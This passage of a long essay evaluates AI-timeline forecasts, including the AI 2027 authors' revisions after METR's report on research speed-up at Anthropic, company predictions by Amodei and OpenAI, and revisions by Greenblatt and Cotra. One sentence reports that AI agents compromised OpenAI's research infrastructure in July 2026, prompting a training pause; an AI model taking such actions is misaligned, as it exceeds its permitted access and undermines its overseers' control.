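Kokotajlo's August inputs implied a coding uplift of only about 2.5x by November. Putting Cotra's 10x into the simple uplift model instead leaves just over one doubling before 20x, which would mean an AC in about April 2027. This is a rough indication, because Cotra's figure covers all research labor, not just coding, but it shows how a single report could move the forecasts so far.

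The report was also far from what the team's model had predicted. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. The authors now used several other methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
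| Staff members' own estimates of labor uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on research automation, extended | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of capability, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Researcher Tom Davidson's toy model of self-reinforcing software progress | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

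Keeping only the runs that also match a 1.2x speed-up in May gave dates later than February 2027. Several of the simple methods ignore any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But most of the inputs describe one company over about one year, so an error in the account of that year would affect several rows at once.

The last row also treats METR's estimate as more or less a fact. A forecaster who had given a fast world only a 4% chance should first ask how likely the estimate is to be wrong. Suppose AI was speeding up progress by either 1.7x (the fast world, with a probability of 4%) or 1.2x (96%). If METR was ten times as likely to report its estimate in the fast world, the chance of being in that world rises to (0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96), or 29%. To reach 50%, the estimate would have to be 24 times as likely in the fast world. METR's own range suggests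 that its evidence wasn't that strong by itself. The authors could fairly reply that they no longer trusted the model that produced the 4%, and that other evidence, including Anthropic's automation figures, pointed the same way.

All of them came to expect an SAR in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI by the end of that year ranged from 35% to 65%. Lifland's forecast changed the most. His August forecast implies a roughly 20% chance of an AC by the end of 2027, and an SAR can't have been more likely than that. To go from 20% to more than 50%, he needed evidence at least four times as likely if an SAR was coming in 2027 as if it wasn't. His median had moved by about five months between April and August.

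### The changes of measure, condition and milestone

The team announced all of the changes below.

| Change | Month | Effect on the dates | Effect on scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's revised time-horizon tests | April | Earlier | Old and new horizons are not directly comparable |
| Kokotajlo's required horizon cut from 3 years to 1 | April | Earlier, by six months at most | None |
| Uplift and revenue alongside time horizon | August | Small, since the methods agreed | None |
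| Time to retrain models during a takeoff | August | Later for superintelligence | None |
| Forecasts assume the fastest technically feasible progress | August | Earlier, or none | A deliberate slowdown voids the forecast |
| SAR replaces AC as the main milestone | November | Makes the move look smaller | A harder test, and a more difficult one to judge |

An AC is defined by whether a company would rather lose its human coders than its AI. The required time horizon is only an input to the forecast, so lowering it can't make Kokotajlo's forecast correct if his date passes without an AC. The same goes for uplift and revenue. The team also kept reporting the time-horizon method's results, so it can't fairly be accused of dropping a measure because the results were inconvenient.

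The new condition, that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, is a more serious matter. Until August it was unclear whether the forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. The team's supplementary materials implied that they did, but the authors admitted that they had not thought much about it and that some of them had been assuming no such slowdown. They then settled on the new condition and edited the materials to match. This should have moved the date earlier for any author who had allowed for a slowdown, even without any news about AI, but made no difference for those who had already been assuming the condition.

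If an SAR arrives in 2027, the authors will have been right, but if it doesn't and somebody has deliberately slowed development, they can say that the forecast never applied. In November they called for such a slowdown, so if anyone takes their advice, it would make their forecast impossible to grade. People who warn of a danger usually hope to prevent it, so this isn't a trick. But whether the forecast applies will depend on how big a slowdown has to be before it counts, and it would be much better to settle that before the end of 2027.

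Using SAR as the main milestone makes the forecast revision look smaller than it is. Someone who compares Kokotajlo's "November 2027" with the later "2027" will think that little has changed, but the later date is for a much harder achievement. His August median for an SAR was around the end of 2028. The switch also suits the evidence, because METR had studied the speed of research as a whole and not just coding. However, both milestones depend on what a company would choose in a hypothetical situation. After the April update, a reader asked how anyone would know when an AC had arrived, and that question is at least as hard to answer for an SAR.

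### Replies to the November update

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that people were updating too quickly. He argued that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and has no bearing on how quickly an SAR would lead to TED-AI. Many people with long timelines expect the delay at that step, because AI will need data from other fields that is slow to collect. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% for TED-AI, but not to the forecast of an SAR in 2027. Somebody who already thought the step would be quick had good reason to move both dates.

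He also thought that computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. If AI's share of the acceleration were 40% instead of 80%, its speed-up would be 2^0.4, or about 1.3x, and much of the case for an SAR in 2027 would disappear. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders have little basis for choosing between those shares.

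In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the update but put the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. He also criticized them for needing METR's report when AI companies had been describing fast internal progress for months. He had already written in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that anyone making a major update had probably been making a mistake beforehand. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5x.

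He has a point about the summer, because Kokotajlo knew in August that Anthropic's staff reported 4x, and he used 2x. But it was reasonable to discount the survey until somebody independent had checked it. METR's trial in 2025 had shown that programmers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, and the people reporting 4x worked for the company that sells the product. METR's estimate isn't completely independent confirmation, because METR reviewed employee surveys as part of its work.

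### Was the lengthening in 2025 a mistake?

Some of the delay in the forecast was necessary whatever happened later, because the model had bugs that needed fixing and progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario on most of the measures the authors later graded. But elifland and colleagues explained at the time that a significant part of the delay came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. If METR is right, that expectation was the model's largest error. In November the authors considered several explanations, including different inputs and changes to the model itself, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

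A 2025 correction fixed a bug, exposed by titotal's test, that gave a speed-up of 3.06x halfway to a superhuman coder instead of the intended 1.87x. Cotra's range for late 2026, 2x to 3x, is closer to the mistaken figure. Fixing the bug was still right, because no one had chosen 3.06x as a forecast and AI development may by now be well past halfway.

Kokotajlo's own judgment has held up better than the adjustments he made to it. In December 2025 he deferred to the model over his own intuition, and in August 2026 he deferred to two colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys suggested. One of them, Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x during the year. Both times, deferring made Kokotajlo's forecast later, and the next news pointed to an earlier date. Two cases are too few to show that he should stop deferring.

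A rough test for overreaction compares how much a forecaster's probability has moved with how much his uncertainty has fallen. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, uncertainty is p(1 − p), and if he updates correctly, the movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, so he presumably gave it about a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland later reported Kokotajlo's figure as about 20%. In November 2026 it was probably 65%, the top of the team's range, since he was the most bullish author. The movement so far is 0.2² + 0.45² = 0.24, and his starting uncertainty was 0.4 × 0.6, also 0.24. His probability has therefore already moved as much as he should have expected it to move by the time the question was settled, but at 65% he is almost as uncertain as when he began.

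This suggests he overreacted at some point, but not when. The 20% may have been too low, the 65% may be too high, or he may have responded correctly to an unusual run of news. A single sequence of three approximate numbers can easily exceed the average.

The authors also published the earlier date much faster than the later one. In November they took five days, and warned readers that the modeling might contain errors. In 2025 they took until December to replace models whose faults they had been correcting since May, although Lifland had moved his own median by July. If an SAR is coming in 2027, a warning in November is far more useful than one in the spring, so the hurry is defensible. But most of the errors in the 2025 models had made the forecast dates too early, and five days is very little time to look for more.

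## AI companies' dated forecasts

Much of the evidence that changed Kokotajlo and his colleagues' forecasts in 2026 came from inside Anthropic. The leaders of Anthropic and its rivals also publish their own dated forecasts. They see unreleased models and internal data first, so they ought to forecast well, but they also sell shares in companies that are worth more if machines will soon do most office work. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that describes a company to regulators and investors before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. If that is the plan, Anthropic has a strong reason to tell people that self-improving AI will arrive soon.

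Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks that forecast as mostly false. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". If 2026 ends without superintelligence, that forecast will be wrong, and the survival formula can't produce a new date because being sure of 2026 leaves no probability for later years. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but she noted that people who expect little from AI are less likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

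### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The host had asked him what AI would do to jobs, and he picked out programming as an area where AI was advancing fastest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code", though he expected programmers would still decide what to build and how the parts should fit together.

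The first date therefore fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026. The word "may" makes the second claim much weaker, but people often leave it out when they quote the claim.

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He complained that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't dismissed 90% of its engineers. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

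Ryan Greenblatt, whose analysis of GPT-5 had influenced Kokotajlo that summer, quoted both statements in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and judged that the prediction had failed. He estimated from public sources and private conversations with Anthropic's staff that AI wrote about half of the lines added to shared codebases at the company. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting single-use scripts as well, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but he didn't think most people would take Amodei to mean that.

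He also objected that Amodei had claimed success, partly retracted the claim and never clearly corrected the record, so journalists reported the original claim. This worried him more than the prediction itself, because Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

In March, Amodei was answering a question about employment in general, and his prediction did not mention Anthropic. By the autumn he was defending it as a claim about Anthropic and some of its partners. He had introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which could support that reading. Greenblatt called the reading charitable. It is, because Anthropic builds coding tools and encourages its staff to use them, so AI's share of the code would be unusually high there.

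Later figures make it possible to date when the prediction came true on that reading. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share of code written by AI at 70–90%, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026). Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said he had written no code himself for more than two months. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code in May at more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. The S-1 put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase in September 2026 at over 90%, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

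| What "the code" means | AI's share around September 2025 | Later figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | About 40%, or 20–25% of code in production | January 2026: about 30% at Microsoft, and 29% of Python functions written in the US | Clearly missed |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September 2026 | 8 to 12 months late |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including single-use scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% | | Perhaps on time |
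| Code merged by some teams at Anthropic | About 90% | | On time |

The 40% and 20–25% figures are the weakest evidence in the table because The Information got them by asking Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude graded Anthropic's prediction "F" based on industry surveys. Nolan's figures for Microsoft and for American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub are better evidence, and they are also far below 90%.

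The second row is the fairest test of what Amodei said in the autumn. The share passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after he spoke, and he had allowed six at most. Greenblatt took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months and roughly a 65% chance of success within six. If the chance per month stayed constant, that forecast left only about a 12% chance of a wait of 14 months or more. The miss is therefore worse than it looked in October 2025, when Greenblatt expected the whole wait to be 9 to 15 months, an estimate that may also have been slightly too short.

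Greenblatt guessed that he would have outscored Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning that he had thought the miss a little more than twice as likely as Amodei had. But he admitted that he hadn't written down a full forecast. Tetlock's experts also remembered giving good odds to what happened, so his estimate should be discounted too.

The S-1 figure is more trustworthy than one given in an interview, because a company can face legal claims over false statements in such a document. Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish the figure somewhere official. But Anthropic had much to gain from a high figure, since it was proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or up to about $64 billion (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

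A high AI share of code is also weaker evidence of automation than it seems. Suppose engineers write as much by hand as before, and AI adds nine lines for each of theirs. AI's share is then 90%, although it has replaced none of their work. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. The typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic said almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. For the third quarter, 金融界 reported an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two statistics may not be quite the same, but a fivefold productivity gain in one quarter is not credible.

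Taylor marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think the number of lines is a relevant measure. That is a good objection, but Amodei chose the measure and should get credit if he meets it. He made a much stronger claim to Benioff, whom he told that teams were roughly ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Greenblatt guessed that the true multiple was less than two, and Anthropic's documentation for a model released that autumn included staff estimates of gains of only 20–40%.

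### Powerful AI by early 2027

In the same month as Amodei's talk, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It wrote in the accompanying post, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks. Amodei had described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

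Greenblatt found in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in the autumn of 2025, that Anthropic stated this forecast more strongly in some documents than in others. Anthropic's post credited the expectation to an essay by Amodei, but he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The formal submission said it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and also that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like the early date was still the company's view.

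On the evening of the coding prediction, Amodei said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years". That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, later than the dates his company was giving the government.

Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. His own estimate was about 6%. If powerful AI does not arrive by then, the result will favor his forecast over Anthropic's by about 1.9 to 1 (0.94 to 0.5). If it does arrive, the result will favor Anthropic's forecast by more than 8 to 1. If Anthropic meant only a 25% chance, as "could" might suggest, those ratios shrink to 1.25 to 1 and about 4 to 1. Anthropic never published a number, so it can choose between these readings after the fact.

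### Greenblatt's milestones

A system could satisfy the part of the definition about proving unsolved theorems and still be unable to do most office jobs, so Greenblatt restated the forecast in terms of work. In his version, powerful AI should be able to automate almost all AI research, the remote part of research in most other sciences, and the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could not do this by the start of July 2027.

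He didn't want to wait that long, and Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions apart from Amodei's about code. So he used *AI 2027* as a template to work out what 2026 would have to look like. In that scenario, AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that the real world of October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. For Anthropic's forecast to come true, those 27 months of progress would have to happen in the 17 months to March 2027, about 1.6 times as fast as in *AI 2027*. Up to October 2025, progress had been slower than in the scenario.

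| Date | What Greenblatt thought the forecast required | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8x as fast; AI succeeds at most tasks that take an engineer a day | Roughly met by June |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x; most two-week tasks | Speed disputed; task length missed |
| September 2026 | 5x; most tasks that take many months | Speed perhaps met by October; task length almost certainly missed |
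| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | No sign of it |
| February 2027 | AI does all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

The judgments in the last column are based mostly on Anthropic's own statements. Its June essay cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Greenblatt had proposed halving METR's figures to allow for the messier tasks inside an AI company, which gives at least eight hours, or one working day. In the same essay, Anthropic wrote that AI could become able to do tasks that take days during 2026 and tasks that take weeks in 2027. By its own estimate, Anthropic was therefore about a year behind the two-week milestone.

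The speed-ups are harder to judge. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and Kokotajlo used a figure of 2x in August. But after METR's autumn report, Cotra put the speed-up of research labor at Anthropic at around 10x, which is more than Greenblatt's September milestone requires. Anthropic could fairly argue that it is on schedule for acceleration, even though its models are late in learning to do long tasks alone.

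That second gap still matters because a company can't fully automate research until its AI can work without help. In September, Claude led about a quarter of the work on Anthropic's next models, according to the news report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, but the December milestone required it to do all of the engineering.

Greenblatt's own forecast for 2026 was too slow. He had expected AI to reach a 16-hour time horizon on METR's tasks at the end of the year, but it did so at least six months earlier. He had also expected AI companies' annualized revenue to be around $100 billion by May 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $67 billion.

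He had written down what each side should do in this situation. If progress was much faster than he expected but slower than Anthropic's forecast required, he would shorten his timeline, and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own, depending on the details. If the June milestones had been fully met, he would have raised his 6% to about 15%, but his median for powerful AI would still have been the start of 2031, far from Anthropic's position. He thought engineering might be automated a year or more before powerful AI arrived, because the last few skills could be hard to train.

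### Has Anthropic kept the forecast?

Anthropic appears to have stopped repeating the date without withdrawing it. Early in 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years, give or take "a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast a decade ahead, but the March 2025 prediction had less than two years to run, so an error that size could be as long as the forecast itself.

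By June Anthropic was less specific about timing. *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of how Anthropic has used AI in its work, and the last stage, in which AI builds and trains its successors, is dated "20XX?". Anthropic wrote that this stage was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Greenblatt read the 2025 forecast as putting that stage around February 2027. Anthropic would hardly have left the year blank eight months before that date if it still expected the stage then.

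The tone became more urgent again in the autumn, when Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered a drastic acceleration of progress "imminent". This forecast concerned the speed of progress and did not restore a date for powerful AI.

It would have been right to lengthen the forecast in June, when models had fallen short of the predicted task lengths, and the faster progress since then is a good reason to shorten it again. Anthropic has published neither revision. Greenblatt had predicted that the company might admit a mistake late or not at all. He thought this mattered more for Anthropic than for most companies because its approach to safety depends on people trusting what it says about its models. By his criteria, the forecast would not fail until mid-2027.

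### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced its dates in a livestream in October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as calling it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described the dates as internal goals and warned that they might be quite wrong. The Information nevertheless reported a "very specific prediction". OpenAI's statements can be read either as goals the company was working towards or as forecasts it considered likely.

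On 6 September 2026 the company declared the first goal met. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a research intern is an AI that does clearly specified research work while people direct it, and the work has to include jobs that would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. The post contains a good deal of evidence about how much its researchers use AI:

- By mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June the figure had been below one.
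- The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI per day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.
- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown.
- Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

Most of this measures use rather than ability. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes this point about the 3.1 figure, which counts the work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An overnight run adds the same amount to the total whether the agent succeeds or fails.

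The evidence closest to the definition is about success rates. OpenAI found that agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Needing help doesn't disqualify an agent as an intern, since real interns need help too and the definition includes human direction. But it raises doubts about the tasks the definition requires, which take a few days and are several times longer. A success rate for those tasks, with the number of interventions, would have been more convincing than everything in the list above.

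OpenAI probably met a modest version of its goal on time. But it chose the definition, did the measuring and announced the result, so its own finding of success is weaker evidence of its ability to forecast than an outside assessment would be.

OpenAI kept March 2028 as the date for its automated researcher. This is consistent if the company was already fairly confident of meeting its September goal, since an expected success gives little reason to change a forecast. But its description of the researcher has changed slightly. In 2025 Altman spoke of "a legitimate AI researcher", and in 2026 the company said it was aiming for one "that can work under human supervision". Almost any useful system could work under supervision, so OpenAI should say well before 2028 how much supervision it has in mind.

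Safety measures may also delay the milestone OpenAI forecast. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for about two weeks and promised to slow down again if it found a risk unacceptable. If it does slow down again and misses the date, the pauses will be a legitimate reason for the delay, but only for the months they added.

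### Beside the independent forecasters

| Forecast | Definition before the date | Published probability | Response when the date came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of code | None | None | Claimed success, then qualified it |
| Anthropic, powerful AI | A long description | None for early 2027 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, research intern | Loose | "Plausible" | Declared success and published usage data |
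| Greenblatt, powerful AI | Tasks and speed-ups by quarter | About 6% | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* authors | Numbers for many items | Medians and ranges | Graded hits and misses |

The companies' forecasts are reasonably specific about dates. "Three to six months" is more specific than most of what independent forecasters publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI both named a month or a season for very ambitious goals. The forecasts are weakest on probabilities. Amodei's 70 or 80 percent is the exception, but it covers such a wide range of years that it will be hard to score before 2029.

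They differ even more in how they account for misses. Lifland and Kokotajlo based the headline grade for their own scenario on a less flattering average than they could have chosen. Amodei had the internal figures in September 2025. If Greenblatt's estimate is right, he could have said that Anthropic was at about half and that he now expected to reach 90% the following year. Saying so would have done him very little harm, because going from a few percent to half in seven months was already remarkable.

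Greenblatt worried that his criticism might lead executives to stop making predictions, and he promised to praise those who made clear ones about the next 3 to 12 months. Anthropic now measures the share of its work that Claude leads, and OpenAI measures how often its agents get stuck and need help. Either company could forecast its measure a year ahead, giving a median and a range. That would test its foresight better than another date for AGI, though vague forecasts are safer for a company than precise ones.

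## How other forecasters revised over the same period

When the milestones a forecaster predicted keep coming late, either the forecaster is biased or the same events surprised everybody. Determining which requires other people's forecasts from the same months. Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra both published numerical forecasts before and after the events that led the *AI 2027* authors to revise theirs. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups of forecasters, including himself.

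### Greenblatt: 25%, 15%, 26%

| When he gave the forecast | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% by the start of 2033 |
| August 2025 | 15% | 45% by the start of 2033 |
| April 2026 | 26% | Median for a slightly easier milestone: early 2031 |

Greenblatt made the August cut just after OpenAI released GPT-5, although progress had been faster than usual. According to his analysis for Redwood Research, time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He still lengthened his timeline because he had thought much faster progress was quite plausible, and conservation of expected evidence required him to update when it didn't happen. He also suspected that most of the gain came from a single jump with OpenAI's o3 model, and expected doublings to take about 170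 days over the next two years.

He estimated that if AI's time horizon doubled every 170 days, it would reach an 80% time horizon of one month in about four years. Reaching that by the start of 2028 would require it to double every 96 days, which he gave a 25% chance. After that milestone, his median estimate was about two years for AI to automate research engineering, and he allowed another three months to a year and a half for it to automate the rest of AI research.

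A reader asked Greenblatt, with good reason in hindsight, whether he was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains why he reversed course the following spring ("SWE" is software engineering). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations. Those two alone wouldn't have changed his forecast much, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again. He now put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. METR had revised its tests in the meantime, so part of this surprise came from better measurement of past months.

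Greenblatt had also seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. These projects need few new ideas and are easy to check, so an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing its mistakes until the program passes. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought they were about 20 times as long, and listed the underestimate as a clear error in his earlier predictions. But he also reported that AI still had poor judgment in many areas, and that its judgment, which most AI research depends on, was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

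He never stated a rule for how far a faster trend should move his forecast, but the steps in his August post come close to one. Nine doublings of 96 days fit between that post and the start of 2028. Nine doublings would end in October 2029 at 170 days each, or in April 2028 at 3.5 months each. Adding two years for research engineering and about ten months for the rest gives September 2032 and February 2031, respectively. His published medians were slightly after the start of 2033 and, for the easier milestone, early 2031. The match is partly luck, because medians don't add up exactly and the 3.5 months refers to 50% time horizons, not 80% ones. Still, he moved about as far as his earlier argument implied, which the record shows for almost no other forecaster.

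His milestone changed between the two posts. In April he emphasized "parity", the point at which the leading company would be better off firing every human who can program or has done machine learning research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and he gave 26% to full automation, where firing all those people would slow progress by only about 5%. The switch to an easier milestone therefore accounts for only four of the fifteen percentage points between August's 15% and April's 30%.

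Greenblatt also warned that his guesses were "pretty reflectively unstable". In the week before he published, he had moved moderately towards longer timelines just by thinking more about the question. He kept the precise figures because he expected rounding to make them slightly worse. A change of three or four points therefore means little, whether it comes from him or from forecasters who don't mention the problem. The fall to 15% and the rise to 26% are probably too big to be that kind of noise.

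Since August 2025, he has mostly erred by expecting progress to be slower than it was. In his Redwood Research analysis of Anthropic's early-2027 forecast, he expected AI to speed up research engineering inside AI companies by about 2x by early 2027. Several months before that date, Cotra's estimate for research labor at Anthropic was around 10x.

### Cotra's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024 and reviewed them in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the top score from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the result was about $30.5 billion.

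In the 2023 debate she had said that she kept overestimating how fast impressive lab results would turn into valuable products, but this time her forecast was too low. The survey's low starting figure may explain part of the error. If she had applied the same growth to $6.4 billion, the starting figure a friend of hers thought was right, she would have forecast about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

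Her medians for the end of 2026 included a longest 50% time horizon of 24 hours (15 to about 40 hours between her 20th and 80th percentiles) and combined revenue of $110 billion. She gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed, a looser standard than Greenblatt's 5%. She gave top-expert-dominating AI a 5% chance.

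She revised her time-horizon forecast after about seven weeks. METR, where she had since started working, estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she didn't take that number literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. With ten months of the year left, she thought her forecast of 24 hours was far too low and guessed over 100 hours instead.

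She conceded this long before the forecast's date, though nothing forced her to. She doubted that her colleagues could build enough long tasks to measure such horizons, so METR might never have scored the forecast. She also questioned whether the measure would still be meaningful for long tasks. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but they can split a month-long project quite well, so an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any size. A colleague suggested measuring how long a task takes a whole team. This would change the measure after a surprising result, but she had already admitted that her forecast was wrong by the old one.

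She left her 10% forecast for automated AI research unchanged. Going from 24 hours to 100 is about two doublings, or roughly ten months of progress at the pace her January forecast implied, so one would expect the 10% to rise as well. She explained that other forecasters had told her in the meantime that 10% seemed a bit high, and that it now felt about right again. Apparently she had lowered her estimate and then raised it back. She also thought that research needed judgment and creativity that AI still lacked. Her explanation is a fair reason for a small update, but the size of this one can't be checked because she didn't say how far she had lowered the estimate.

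### Ten tasks, and one disputed paper

In January, Cotra had also named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year. She gave it about an 80% chance on five of them and about a 20% chance on five harder ones. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026*, with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
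| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
| Designing games | Make a poor but playable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a much better and longer game | Not done |
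| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The paper-writing part of Cotra's forecast was the hardest to judge. After AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers accepted, she announced on X that her forecast had clearly failed. Several people replied that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she agreed that this made the outcome ambiguous, and added in a footnote that AI writes so badly that the task might not be done even by December. But she still considered the forecast wrong in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made it.

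Her January forecast still held as worded, since she had specified a paper written "from scratch". She gave up a technically correct prediction because it missed what she had meant, whereas forecasters usually excuse a prediction that failed as worded by saying it was right in spirit. However, a miss in this direction also supports her wider warning that nobody is ready for what is coming, so it hurt her less than it might seem. Her best decision was to publish both readings and leave the label as "ambiguous".

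Overall, she concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but this depends on the doubtful cases. She had expected about five of the ten by the end of the year, four from the easier list and one from the harder. At a steady pace, about three would have been met by mid-August. Four had been met if both the visual novel and the paper count, which is about 30% ahead of that pace, but without the paper there were three, which is on schedule. A count this small is weak evidence, and she was also judging how close the unfinished tasks were.

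One task also changed slightly between January and August. The original task was for AI to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, and the August version was to match a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier. The change didn't affect the score because AI had done neither.

Cotra again declined to raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones automatically. She had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. The tasks were therefore already weak indicators in January, and it would have been useful to say so then. In November she called METR's report on Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

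### Todd's comparison

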